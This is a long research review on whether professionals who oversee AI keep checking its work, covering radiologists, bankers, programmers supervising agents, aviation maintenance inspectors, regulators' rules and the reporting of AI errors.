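Identity threat is easier to measure with a questionnaire. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between autumn 2017 and spring 2019. In 2016, the year before the survey began, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, though Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is still growing.

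Participants read about an AI system called Sherlock, whose treatment recommendations agreed with those of renowned cancer boards 90% of the time. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about threats to doctors' recognition (their status as experts) and capabilities (their autonomy, influence over decisions and ability to care for patients). Other statements measured resistance, such as not wanting Sherlock to change how participants made clinical decisions.

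Both kinds of threat were associated with greater resistance, but when the researchers analysed them together, only threats to capabilities predicted resistance directly. These doctors and students seem to have minded losing control over patients' care more than losing prestige, which is at least compatible with a concern for standards.

Students felt more threatened than physicians (2.8 against 1.9 on a six-point scale) and were more resistant (3.6 against 3.1 on a five-point scale). *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers* describes a Swiss survey in which students were also more likely than radiologists to see AI as a threat. A profession that hopes pride will keep its overseers careful may therefore have the most reason to worry about its newest members.

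A doctor who doesn't want Sherlock to change their decisions might study its advice or never open it, so resistance alone doesn't show whether someone would check an AI's work. Jussupow and colleagues suggest that identity threat could worsen decisions in two ways. Threatened doctors may reject an AI's advice as soon as it contradicts them, even when the advice is right. Doctors who plan to concentrate on soft skills and leave analysis to the AI, as several participants did, might instead delegate important tasks without considering them in detail. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI, describing radiology in similar terms: "We're stuck between distrust and dependence."

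### Radiologists in three departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists at a large American teaching hospital used AI in their daily work. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Each of the three departments studied had its own AI tool. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from theirs in most of the cases observed.

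| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available | CT scans in thin slices | Eight mammogram views | One X-ray of the hand and wrist |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated it | Dismissed it after a brief look | Looked again at the same X-ray |
| Changed the diagnosis | Regularly | Seldom | Seldom |

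The lung specialists zoomed in on each area the AI had marked, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. The AI had marked three possible growths that one specialist had not. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

Breast specialists each read more than 100 patients' images on a typical day, at under three minutes a patient. They had spent years reviewing unexplained results that disagreed with their own, and one said that evaluating them was "not worth my time". In the bone-age department, the AI's answers often baffled radiologists, since it gave a child's bone age in years and months while their reference book went up in whole years. They could only recheck the same X-ray and book, so a second look rarely changed their minds.

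Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that doctors in these two departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection. Nearly all of their examples show doctors ignoring it, which is the opposite of following wrong advice.

Professional identity does not explain the difference well. All of them were radiologists at the same hospital who took their responsibility to patients seriously, and attitudes to AI did not differ significantly between departments. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended more on how much time the radiologists had, whether the AI could reduce their uncertainty, and whether they could use their images to investigate its answer. The departments differed in all three, so the study can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that committed professionals will stop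 questioning an AI if they lack the time or means to do it.

The breast specialists had already searched the whole image themselves, so if most of the AI's extra marks were harmless, dismissing them quickly could have been sensible. Ignoring the AI may also have had drawbacks. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after further images. The hospital did not have full information about what later happened to patients, so nobody could say how often the AI had been right.

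The lung specialists also depended on the AI, even though they questioned it carefully. When technical problems stopped the tool from working, one radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, put the case aside while she waited, and was reluctant to write the report without the tool.

### Bankers who did or did not question their tools

How a team divides its work can also affect whether anyone questions a tool. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of four groups in an investment bank that used software to analyse financial data. In some groups, junior bankers ran the software and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In others, junior bankers also interpreted the results, and senior bankers commented on their reasoning.

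Junior and senior bankers who split the work both routinely took the software's algorithms for granted without understanding them. Those who interpreted the results together were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis.

Bankers in every group, including those who took the algorithms for granted, had ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy. But these checks could still miss a bad assumption. Suppose the software values a company by assuming that its sales will keep growing at the same rate. The junior banker confirms that the figures are correct, and the senior banker confirms that the valuation looks reasonable. Both have done their part, but neither has asked whether the growth rate is realistic.

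The bankers' colleagues were therefore a better safeguard when they discussed the reasoning as well as the result. Status may affect whether they do this. Anthony (2018) proposed in an earlier theoretical essay, part of *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, that status can affect whether people try to understand the assumptions in their tools. A junior banker might hesitate to question software that all the senior bankers rely on.

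Splitting the work also limited the expertise that junior bankers developed, much as robotic surgery did for trainee surgeons. But Anthony observed groups that already worked in different ways, and they may have differed in other respects, such as the kind of analysis they did.

### Programmers who supervise agents

Software engineers are still responsible for their code but have lost some of the work that made them proud of it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that many practitioners had seen writing code as a personal accomplishment and proof of their competence. One now felt like "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code".

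Some developers have also lost a feeling for how the code fits together. In *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a developer named Adams compares working with agents to being an air-traffic controller and grieves for the deep immersion of earlier work. Another, Beck, had loved knowing a program so well that he could predict what would happen when he changed one part. Losing that familiarity takes away a pleasure, but it could also matter for oversight, because someone who knows what a change should do is more likely to notice when it does something else.

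Colleagues may have less influence too. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that engineers talk with their peers less when they program with AI, and feel less in control of the code. Reviewers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that programmers take criticism of AI-written code less personally, possibly because they feel less ownership of it. This makes reviews friendlier, but it also gives programmers less reason to get the code right before a colleague sees it.

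People can come to take pride in other parts of their job. One interviewee was trying to persuade a team that their "baby" was the design document, not the code, and human reviewers in the same study turned to higher-level concerns. If AI reliably removes the small mistakes, focusing on those concerns could be a better use of reviewers' skill. Silent defects would remain a problem, because code can still depart from a sound design.

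Programmers still say they are responsible for code that AI wrote. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) found this principle in developers' discussions, along with grief and disillusionment about what software development had become. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) felt strained by being "still responsible for the consequences of that code" while having much less control over it.

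*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) provides some support for the prediction that professionals will defend their standards. Huang observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers made the design and implementation decisions themselves because they insisted on good software, and they used their expertise to control what the agents did. But they also enjoyed working with agents. Their care seems to have come from confidence in their own judgement, and developers who feel displaced might behave differently.

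Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without looking closely, perhaps because their pride in good code does not extend to every part of an overseer's job. Programmers have long judged one another by their code, while approving an agent's commands is a new task with few traditions. Tiredness is another possible explanation, since many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found supervision mentally demanding, even though most said agents had reduced their workload.

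Eye-tracking measures attention more directly than self-reports do. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), eye-tracking research has found that AI-generated code receives less visual attention, which may be a sign of overconfidence. This research doesn't show that a changed sense of craft is the cause.

### The "Cybernetic Teammate" experiment

AI can also make professionals feel better about their work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it, and those who used AI reported more positive emotions.

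AI also reduced the differences between specialists' proposals. Without it, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI.

These results suggest that working with AI does not necessarily threaten people's identity. The loan consultants no longer made the decision that defined their job, whereas the professionals at Procter & Gamble were still developing their own ideas. AI mainly improved the quality of the ideas, and human judgement remained useful for choosing among them.

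Oversight could still become harder when specialities blur. A marketing specialist who uses AI to propose a new ingredient may not know enough chemistry to tell whether it would work. Normally a chemist on the team could object, but a firm that learns that one person with AI can match a team may leave the chemist out. The experiment measured the quality of proposals and people's feelings, which don't show how well those people would catch an AI's mistakes.

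### Linking identity to the catch rate

Interviews and observation can show why a consultant falsified a form or a radiologist ignored a mark, but they rarely show how many of an AI's errors people catch. The 1998 flight-simulator study did link pilots' sense of accountability to fewer errors, but feeling accountable for one part of the job is narrower than professional identity.

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2020), another study Jussupow worked on, 47 medical students and junior doctors used lung scans to decide whether patients had a chronic lung disease. They were right in 77% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice from an AI and 55% with wrong advice. The study found no detectable difference in self-rated expertise between those who withstood the wrong advice and those who followed it. One participant thought it would be "stupid not to believe" the system, while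 another tried not to look at its advice to avoid being distracted.

The researchers traced many of the wrong decisions to participants' failure to monitor their own reasoning or the system's. This suggests that such monitoring is a habit training might improve, but it does not show whether people with a stronger professional identity are more likely to have that habit.

Combining this experiment with the earlier questions about identity threat would test the two predictions. If threat makes people defend their standards, those who feel most threatened should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. If they reject more of both, they are probably protecting their status. If they accept more wrong advice, that would support the withdrawal prediction. Researchers could also randomly assign participants to be told that the AI will replace them or that it will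 assist them, to test whether the threat itself changes how well they check.

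## Aviation maintenance: inspection, sign-off and drift from procedure

In airline maintenance, a task card lists the steps of a job, a licensed engineer signs to certify that the work is complete, and a second qualified person independently inspects critical systems such as the flight controls. Some jobs also end with a functional check, such as running an engine to look for leaks. Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, considers functional checks generally more effective than a second inspection, and a second inspection more effective than technicians checking their own work. Designing a part so that nobody can fit it wrongly works better than any of these.

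A second inspection helps only if the inspector can see what the first person missed. In January 2003, a small airliner crashed after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. The plane was overloaded and tail-heavy, and the pilots could not push the nose down far enough because a mechanic had wrongly adjusted a control cable just over a day earlier. The mechanic was doing the job for the first time, and the inspector who signed for the second inspection was also training him. Both misunderstood the manual and skipped a step that might have revealed the mistake.

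### Procedural drift and hidden errors

People can also skip steps they fully understand. In procedural drift, everyday practice gradually departs from written procedure until the departure seems normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. After several earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and they came to accept the damage as an ordinary risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It can happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision can look reasonable compared with the one before.

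Missing rubber seals nearly brought down an Eastern Airlines jet in 1983. The airline's mechanics regularly replaced small magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from engine oil. They had always picked up the plugs from the foreman's office, and one mechanic had always found the seals already fitted. One night the office had no plugs, so he took three from the stock room, each bagged and tagged as serviceable. He and a colleague fitted them to all three engines without noticing that the seals were missing. The engines leaked oil and stopped during the next day's flight, and the crew restarted one at about 4,000 feet.

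The mechanics had little chance to learn from experience that this could happen. According to Hobbs's figures, the airline had changed more than 100,000 plugs and had 12 earlier incidents involving seals or the fitting of plugs, or about one for every 8,000 changes. A mechanic who had done the job 100 times had only about a 1% chance of having caused one. Managers knew about all 12, but each time they wrongly blamed the mechanics and left the procedure alone, so the practice continued.

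Some maintenance errors stay hidden for years. A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 flew more than 12,000 times after a faulty repair to the bulkhead at the rear of its cabin. It went through six major checks, which included a visual inspection of the bulkhead, before the bulkhead failed in 1985 and 520 people died. An engineer who skips an inspection finishes work earlier and may never hear of the consequences. Once colleagues accept a shortcut, it can persist without anyone reconsidering it, like the standing permissions that programmers grant to coding agents.

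### How often engineers departed from procedure before AI

Any claim that AI has made technicians less careful needs a baseline, and technicians did not always follow procedure before AI. In late 1998, the agency that is now the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) sent a survey to about 4,600 licensed engineers, and 1,359 replied. ATSB (2001) reports the results, and Hobbs later compared them with surveys from other countries. The table combines figures from both sources.

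| What maintenance staff reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Departed from the formal procedure on their most recent task (Europe) | 34% |
| Had signed off a task before it was complete (Australia) | over 30% |
| Skipped a required functional check in the past year (airline staff) | over 30% |
| Used an unofficial source, such as a personal notebook, in the past six months (airline staff) | about 50% |
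| Corrected a colleague's error in the past year without recording it (Australia) | 63% |

European technicians most often said they departed from procedure because they had an easier or quicker way to do the job, or because the procedure was unclear. They may often have been right. In an American survey, only 18% of technicians agreed that the manual described the easiest way to do a procedure, and only 13% agreed that its writer understood how they did maintenance. Hobbs warns that enforcing an unnecessary or badly designed rule can do more harm than good. Departing from procedure is therefore not always a lapse in standards, whether or not AI is involved.

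Some departures from procedure were plainly dangerous. In one case from the Australian survey, an engineer had to certify work by colleagues who were not licensed for that type of aircraft. One of them had removed only some of a panel's screws, lifted the edge and looked inside with a torch. By the time the engineer came to sign, the access stands were gone and the panel looked secure from the ground, so he signed without inspecting it up close. Another engineer and the pilot also failed to notice the problem before the flight, and the panel was missing when the aircraft landed.

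Engineers in the Australian survey described 610 incidents. Shortcuts made up 16% of the unsafe acts, second to memory lapses at 18%, and time pressure was the most common contributing factor. One respondent complained that managers demanded that staff follow procedures to the letter but also told them to "use common sense". A shortcut often did no harm until someone made another mistake. One engineer went against the manual by disconnecting a plug to make a job easier, and left a work stand beside it as a reminder. Someone moved the stand, and the engineer remembered the plug only after getting home.

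Company records would not have shown much of this. Engineers had officially reported 88% of the incidents that damaged an aircraft, but only half of the less serious ones, such as errors that someone caught and corrected. An airline that compared its error reports from before and after introducing AI could easily be misled, because a system that automatically records every defect might raise the number of known errors even if technicians were working as carefully as before.

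Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so they can't show whether practice was getting worse. The ATSB found no evidence that maintenance errors became more or less frequent in Australia between 1990 and 2000. The accident record can evidently stay fairly stable even when people often depart from procedure. Organisations can correct a weak procedure, though sometimes only after people have died. Five weeks after the Charlotte crash, the manufacturer added a functional check that measured the full movement of the controls.

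### Aloha Airlines and the limits of human inspection

In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin skin and structure on a flight between two Hawaiian islands. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, but the pilots landed it. American investigators concluded that the airline had failed to detect significant fatigue damage and separation between bonded layers of the fuselage. Hobbs explains that the accident made the human side of inspection a major concern, particularly in the United States.

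Even a conscientious inspector can miss a crack. People see fine detail only in a small central part of their vision, so they are less likely to find a crack they don't look at directly. They can also look straight at a defect without recognising it. Hobbs thinks the vigilance decrement is a particular risk for people who inspect large numbers of turbine blades. Many inspectors also work at night, and the ATSB found that incidents at large airlines were most likely at about three in the morning, after allowing for how many people were at work.

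Airlines inspect the same structures repeatedly, so they have more than one chance to find a growing crack. If each inspection had a 60% chance of finding it and the misses were independent, at least one of three inspections would find it 94% of the time. But misses are often not independent. A crack may be where every inspector would have trouble seeing it, and inspectors who know that a colleague recently checked the area may expect to find nothing.

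### What AI does in the hangar

AI could help with this kind of tedious work. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that examine images of engine blades, cameras and drones that scan the airframe for cracks and corrosion, and software that predicts failures from sensor data. The paper cites GE Aerospace's statement that its blade-inspection tool halves inspection time. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and a faster inspection doesn't necessarily find more defects.

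In late 2024, GE Aerospace began using AI-guided robots to inspect turbine disks, which spin at great speed inside an engine. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026), an article published by the company, explains that the robots scan the disk and an inspector then studies the images on a screen. Sam Blazek, who leads the work, used to inspect parts with a flashlight and a mirror. The inspector can now do another job during the scan, but a person still decides whether to accept, repair or reject the part. The article gives no figures for how many defects the robots or the inspectors miss.

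Inspectors who work this way may be less tired and have more attention left for difficult decisions. But they see only what the robot's cameras have captured, and if they look mainly at the areas the system has marked, they may miss defects elsewhere, as radiologists can when software marks areas of a mammogram.

Fault prediction software can also determine whether anyone inspects a part at all. Airlines have traditionally inspected many parts on a fixed schedule, but software now lets them wait until sensor data suggest a problem. If the software misses a developing fault, technicians may not open the panel in time to notice it. But technicians who take apart a working system may also put it back together wrongly. Eastern's mechanics introduced their error during a routine check meant to give early warning of engine failure. A good prediction system could therefore make flying safer even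 if technicians inspected less.

### People and machines inspecting the same blades

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022), by independent researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, compared 50 engine maintenance staff with three technologies. Eighteen of the staff inspected parts every day. The people and machines examined the same compressor blades or images of them.

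| What they inspected | People's accuracy | Technology's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 118 photographs of separate blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (image-processing software) |
| 20 images taken inside an engine | 63.8% | 47.4% (prototype AI) |
| 26 blades that people could handle | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

The results are weak evidence of how good AI inspection is now. The AI was a commercial prototype from 2022 or earlier, and it was given still images instead of the video it would get in practice. The researchers also deliberately included many hard-to-detect defects. Their 3D scanner found every defect, but it took about 55 seconds per blade, compared with 22 for a person, and it can't be used on blades inside an assembled engine.

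The findings on consistency are more likely to remain relevant. When people saw the same blade twice, they reached the same decision 82.5% of the time, while all three technologies did so every time. A consistent machine is easier to test, but running the same image through it again won't find a defect it missed the first time. If many airlines bought the same system, they would all tend to miss the same kinds of defects. A human colleague is less reliable but may be more useful as a second inspector, because they sometimes disagree with the first.

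The researchers tested people and software separately, so the study can't show how many of the software's errors an inspector would catch. An inspector who finds 76% of defects and software that finds 42% would together find about 86% if they missed defects independently. The true figure would probably be lower, because people and software both did poorly on small dents. It would be lower still if inspectors searched less thoroughly after seeing the software's result. But the software caught every curled blade tip, while people missed 11%, so even this weak system could have helped a careful inspector.

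### What maintainers think of AI

Miller and colleagues surveyed aviation maintenance staff online between June 2025 and February 2026 and received 102 complete responses. About a third came from managers, slightly more from technicians and the rest from people in other roles. The survey found that:

- 37% trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42% were neutral and about 20% did not trust it;
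- about 29% would trust an AI agent to decide without their intervention;
- 89% thought it very or extremely important to be able to override an AI's decisions and stay involved.

Miller and colleagues put the last figure at 96% by including people who called it "somewhat" important. Their finding that 72% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions likewise includes less confident people, as only about 21% were very or extremely confident of this. The sample is also small, so even if it had been random, the 37% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction.

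They consider this level of trust too low and want the industry to raise it through training and better explanations of how the systems work. But trust is useful only if it matches how reliable a system is. A technician who distrusts a poor system has good reason to keep checking it, and raising trust without improving the system could make oversight worse. Better training might also lower trust by showing technicians where the system fails.

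None of these answers measures vigilance. A technician can value the power to override an AI but never use it, and using it well requires noticing that something is wrong. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew their prescribing software made mistakes but still followed many of its wrong alerts. The Australian survey came closer to measuring behaviour because it asked engineers what they had done. Researchers could ask technicians who use AI similar questions, such as whether they have signed for a part in the past year after looking only at the areas the system marked.

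A broader survey by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same limitation, because it recorded people's opinions and not whether anyone had lost a skill. Aviation professionals rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and around two-thirds rejected at least one of the proposed uses, according to Aerospace Testing International. They also worried, reasonably, that people would lose knowledge and abilities if AI took over their tasks.

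### From the cockpit to the hangar

Neither the blade comparison nor these surveys followed technicians before and after an employer introduced AI, so they can't show whether AI changed how many defects technicians found, how carefully they signed off work or how closely they followed procedure. Researchers have studied automation much more thoroughly in cockpits, and some of those findings probably apply to maintenance.

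In the flight-simulator experiments, people became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. An inspector who studies a robot's images after the scan could give them full attention. But Miller and colleagues describe a shortage of technicians that the industry expects to last 20 years, so employers may not allow time for this. Complacency is therefore likely in hangars too, especially where managers fill the time the robot saves with more work for inspectors.

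Other findings about pilots transfer less well to maintenance. Pilots are in danger when their aircraft is, and recorders preserve much of what they do. They may also discover within seconds that they have relied too much on automation. Hobbs thinks maintenance staff have more in common with doctors, whose mistakes can also stay hidden. The studies of mammograms and circuit boards are better guides to blade inspection, because participants searched images for defects that a machine had missed and found fewer of them when they worked with the machine than without it.

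Pilots lose mental skills they don't use, which may be a useful warning for technicians who let AI diagnose faults, since diagnosis is mostly mental work. But evidence from pilots and radiologists can't show whether technicians will sign off an AI's inspection without looking. An airline could find out by introducing a system at randomly chosen hangars first and regularly adding blades with known defects to the work at every hangar. It would also need to observe which checks people did, because the old surveys show that a signature doesn't guarantee that a check was done.

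### What aviation regulators say about AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rejects the idea of an AI colleague. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes the principle "Avoid Personification", which means that people should treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human. The FAA argues that human-like language makes it unclear who is responsible for safety. Such language could also lead pilots to expect an AI to fail as a person would, though it may malfunction quite differently. The roadmap therefore rules out calling an AI a copilot or treating it as part of crew resource management, the practices that help a crew work together. The AI's designer and maintainer are accountable for it unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

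The FAA bases this principle on experience with automation, not on an experiment testing the effect of the words themselves. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, calling an AI an employee made little difference to most managers. But the FAA's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on such an effect, because an airline still needs to know whom to question after a failure. Although the roadmap mainly covers systems used in flight and mentions maintenance only briefly, the same reasoning applies to a technician who signs off on an AI's inspection.

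EASA is more comfortable with the language of teamwork. The 2024 guidance from EASA classifies AI systems partly by how much authority they leave to the human user:

| Level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies or analyses information, or helps a person decide | Full |
| 2A ("cooperation") | Decides and acts, but a person can check every decision and stop any action | Full |
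| 2B ("collaboration") | Decides and acts with some independence, under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

GE Aerospace's robots would probably belong at Level 1, because an inspector decides what happens to the part. But these levels describe how people are supposed to use a system. An inspector with full authority who accepts every result has in practice left the decision to the AI.

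EASA (2026) recognises part of this problem. It told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, in a paper, that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants people to have a clear and workable role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. It also suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

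Much of this is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply those specifications to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on Level 3 systems, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026).

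EASA says an AI tool should be formally qualified, meaning shown to be reliable enough for its purpose, if a maintenance organisation relies on its output without fully and independently verifying it. The level of qualification should match the risk. A tool whose output is verified this way may not need qualification, so this part of EASA's approach depends on people continuing to check.

Leaving an inspection tool unqualified is sensible as long as people really verify its output. Suppose an organisation avoids qualifying a blade-inspection system by promising that an engineer will examine every blade. After a year without a serious miss, the engineers begin to examine only the blades that the system has marked. The organisation now relies on an unqualified tool, although its records still contain a signature for every blade. An auditor would not find the problem in those records, but might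 find it by slipping a damaged blade into the batch.

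## Reporting errors when an AI made them

An airline can plant a damaged blade to find out whether engineers still look at every blade, but it can't plant every kind of error. It learns about most of the others only if someone reports them. The erosion argument predicts that people who work with AI will report errors less often.

### What error reports are for

In December 1974, after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

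The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The FAA helps pay for the system, but NASA runs it so that people don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that polices them, as the pilots' association AOPA explains. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts may phone the person who filed a report to clarify it. They then remove everything that identifies the person and destroy the original.

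The FAA also waives the penalty for inadvertently breaking a rule if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. This is a strict form of just culture, a reporting policy of punishing reckless conduct but not honest mistakes. It is strict because an honest mistake can still be punished if it causes an accident.

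A similar policy for people who oversee AI would have to deal with approval fatigue. A reviewer who reads an agent's work and misses a defect has made an honest mistake, unlike one who knowingly signs off without opening the file. Someone who approves the hundredth request of the day by habit is somewhere in between. If the organisation punishes that person as reckless, others will keep quiet about doing the same, and managers may not find out that their approval prompts have stopped working.

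### Psychological safety and Edmondson's drug errors

People also need to trust their own team. Psychological safety is the belief that team members can admit mistakes, ask for help or raise problems without suffering for it. The idea draws heavily on a 1996 study in which Amy Edmondson found the opposite of what she expected.

In Edmondson's study of eight units at two teaching hospitals, the units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected drug errors, with a correlation of 0.74, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. She surveyed the staff, while trained investigators spent six months looking for errors using patients' charts, visits and confidential reports.

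She concluded that staff in these units were more willing to report errors, and two other results support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, which could have been chance. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

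Edmondson studied only eight units, and she accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected. But a more recent study at a Japanese university hospital, *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, similarly found that departments with better teamwork and more safety-minded supervisors recorded more incidents. It is less clear that openness makes patients safer. In the review *Psychological safety and patient safety*, only five of nine studies found a significant relationship between psychological safety and patient safety.

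An increase in reports can also be misleading if it is measured from an unusually low year. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, slightly fewer than the 107,879 it received in 2019. NASA called the 52% increase between 2020 and 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb, but the pandemic had sharply reduced flying in 2020.

The number of reports about an AI system depends on how many errors it makes, what share of them people notice, and what share of those they report. In this invented example, three quite different changes each halve the count:

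| | AI errors | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 60% | 10% | 12 |
| The AI improves | 100 | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Overseers pay less attention | 200 | 30% | 10% | 6 |
| Overseers report less of what they find | 200 | 60% | 5% | 6 |

A manager who sees only the last column can't tell whether the result is good or bad. Only the bottom row shows an erosion of reporting, and the manager can't detect it without knowing how many errors people noticed.

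### From an agent's mistake to a report

Suppose a coding agent writes a program that sends appointment reminders for a clinic, but the program doesn't account for daylight saving time. A reviewer notices the error, corrects one line, approves the change and tells nobody. A month later, the agent makes the same mistake in another team's code, and that team's reviewer misses it. The first reviewer did the job well, but reporting the error might have prevented the second mistake.

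A reviewer must notice a mistake before reporting it, which is especially difficult when the AI has left something out. *MDEF-AI*, which proposes a way of evaluating AI that advises doctors, points out that a system that fails to raise an alarm leaves no record of the failure. If a doctor relies on the lack of an alarm and misses a diagnosis, the hospital records the omission as the doctor's.

The reviewer must also see the mistake as worth reporting, rather than as a routine correction. Doctors who use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, often have to make this judgment. In Blease, Kharko and colleagues' *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), 32% of the 141 British family doctors who used a scribe said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always.

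At a conference in Birmingham, a panel on a British pilot of an AI scribe mentioned that the scribe got things wrong about one time in ten. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting*, relying on an unnamed attendee, reports that an argument followed over why nobody had to report these errors. Correcting a draft is part of a doctor's job, but a scribe that invents a dose has failed even if the doctor fixes it.

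Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a patient who was having serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A doctor who only corrects that line protects the patient, but the vendor doesn't learn that its software can reverse a treatment decision.

Even a reviewer who wants to report an agent's mistake may not know whom to tell. The agent's vendor, the colleague who gave it the task and the team that maintains its instructions could each have caused the problem. Clinicians who use electronic medical records face similar difficulties. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Swiss physicians, 398 of whom had experienced a safety incident involving such records in the previous four weeks. Of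 these, 41% told colleagues, 32% used an incident reporting system and 26% told the IT department or vendor. About half used no formal channel, and 17.6% told nobody. Some vendors' contracts also restrict clinicians from sharing screenshots or other evidence of a fault.

Finally, a reviewer needs to believe that a report will achieve something. ASRS passes warnings to people who can act on them and publishes examples of the actions they took. After one warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might misread in bad weather. A programmer who reports an agent's mistake and sees it again a week later has little reason to report the next one.

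A report can reveal a much larger problem than the person making it knows about. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania agency that collects incident reports, describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving alarms about patients' heart rhythms one Sunday night. She tested her colleagues' pagers, found that none worked and told the nursing supervisor. The failure affected the whole hospital, but nobody else had noticed. If she had arranged for someone to watch the monitor on her own unit without reporting the failure, patients elsewhere would have remained at risk.

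### Why reporting might rise or fall

People might report more errors when an AI made them. *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* identifies real or imagined risk to the person reporting as a central reason nurses stay silent. Reporting an agent's error doesn't get a colleague into trouble or start a quarrel. A team that hesitates to record a junior programmer's mistakes might readily record an agent's.

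This applies best to errors that the overseer catches. If an error escapes, the overseer who reports it also admits approving it, so blaming the AI implicates them too. Overseers may still be tempted to shift the blame to an AI employee, as some managers did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, even though an investigator can see who approved the work.

Reports seem most likely to fall for errors that overseers catch. An overseer may see an agent's mistake as a rough draft to edit rather than an incident to report, and when the agent has no clear owner, it is unclear who has to report its mistakes. An organisation could therefore lose reports of caught errors because they seem trivial, as well as reports of missed errors because they are embarrassing.

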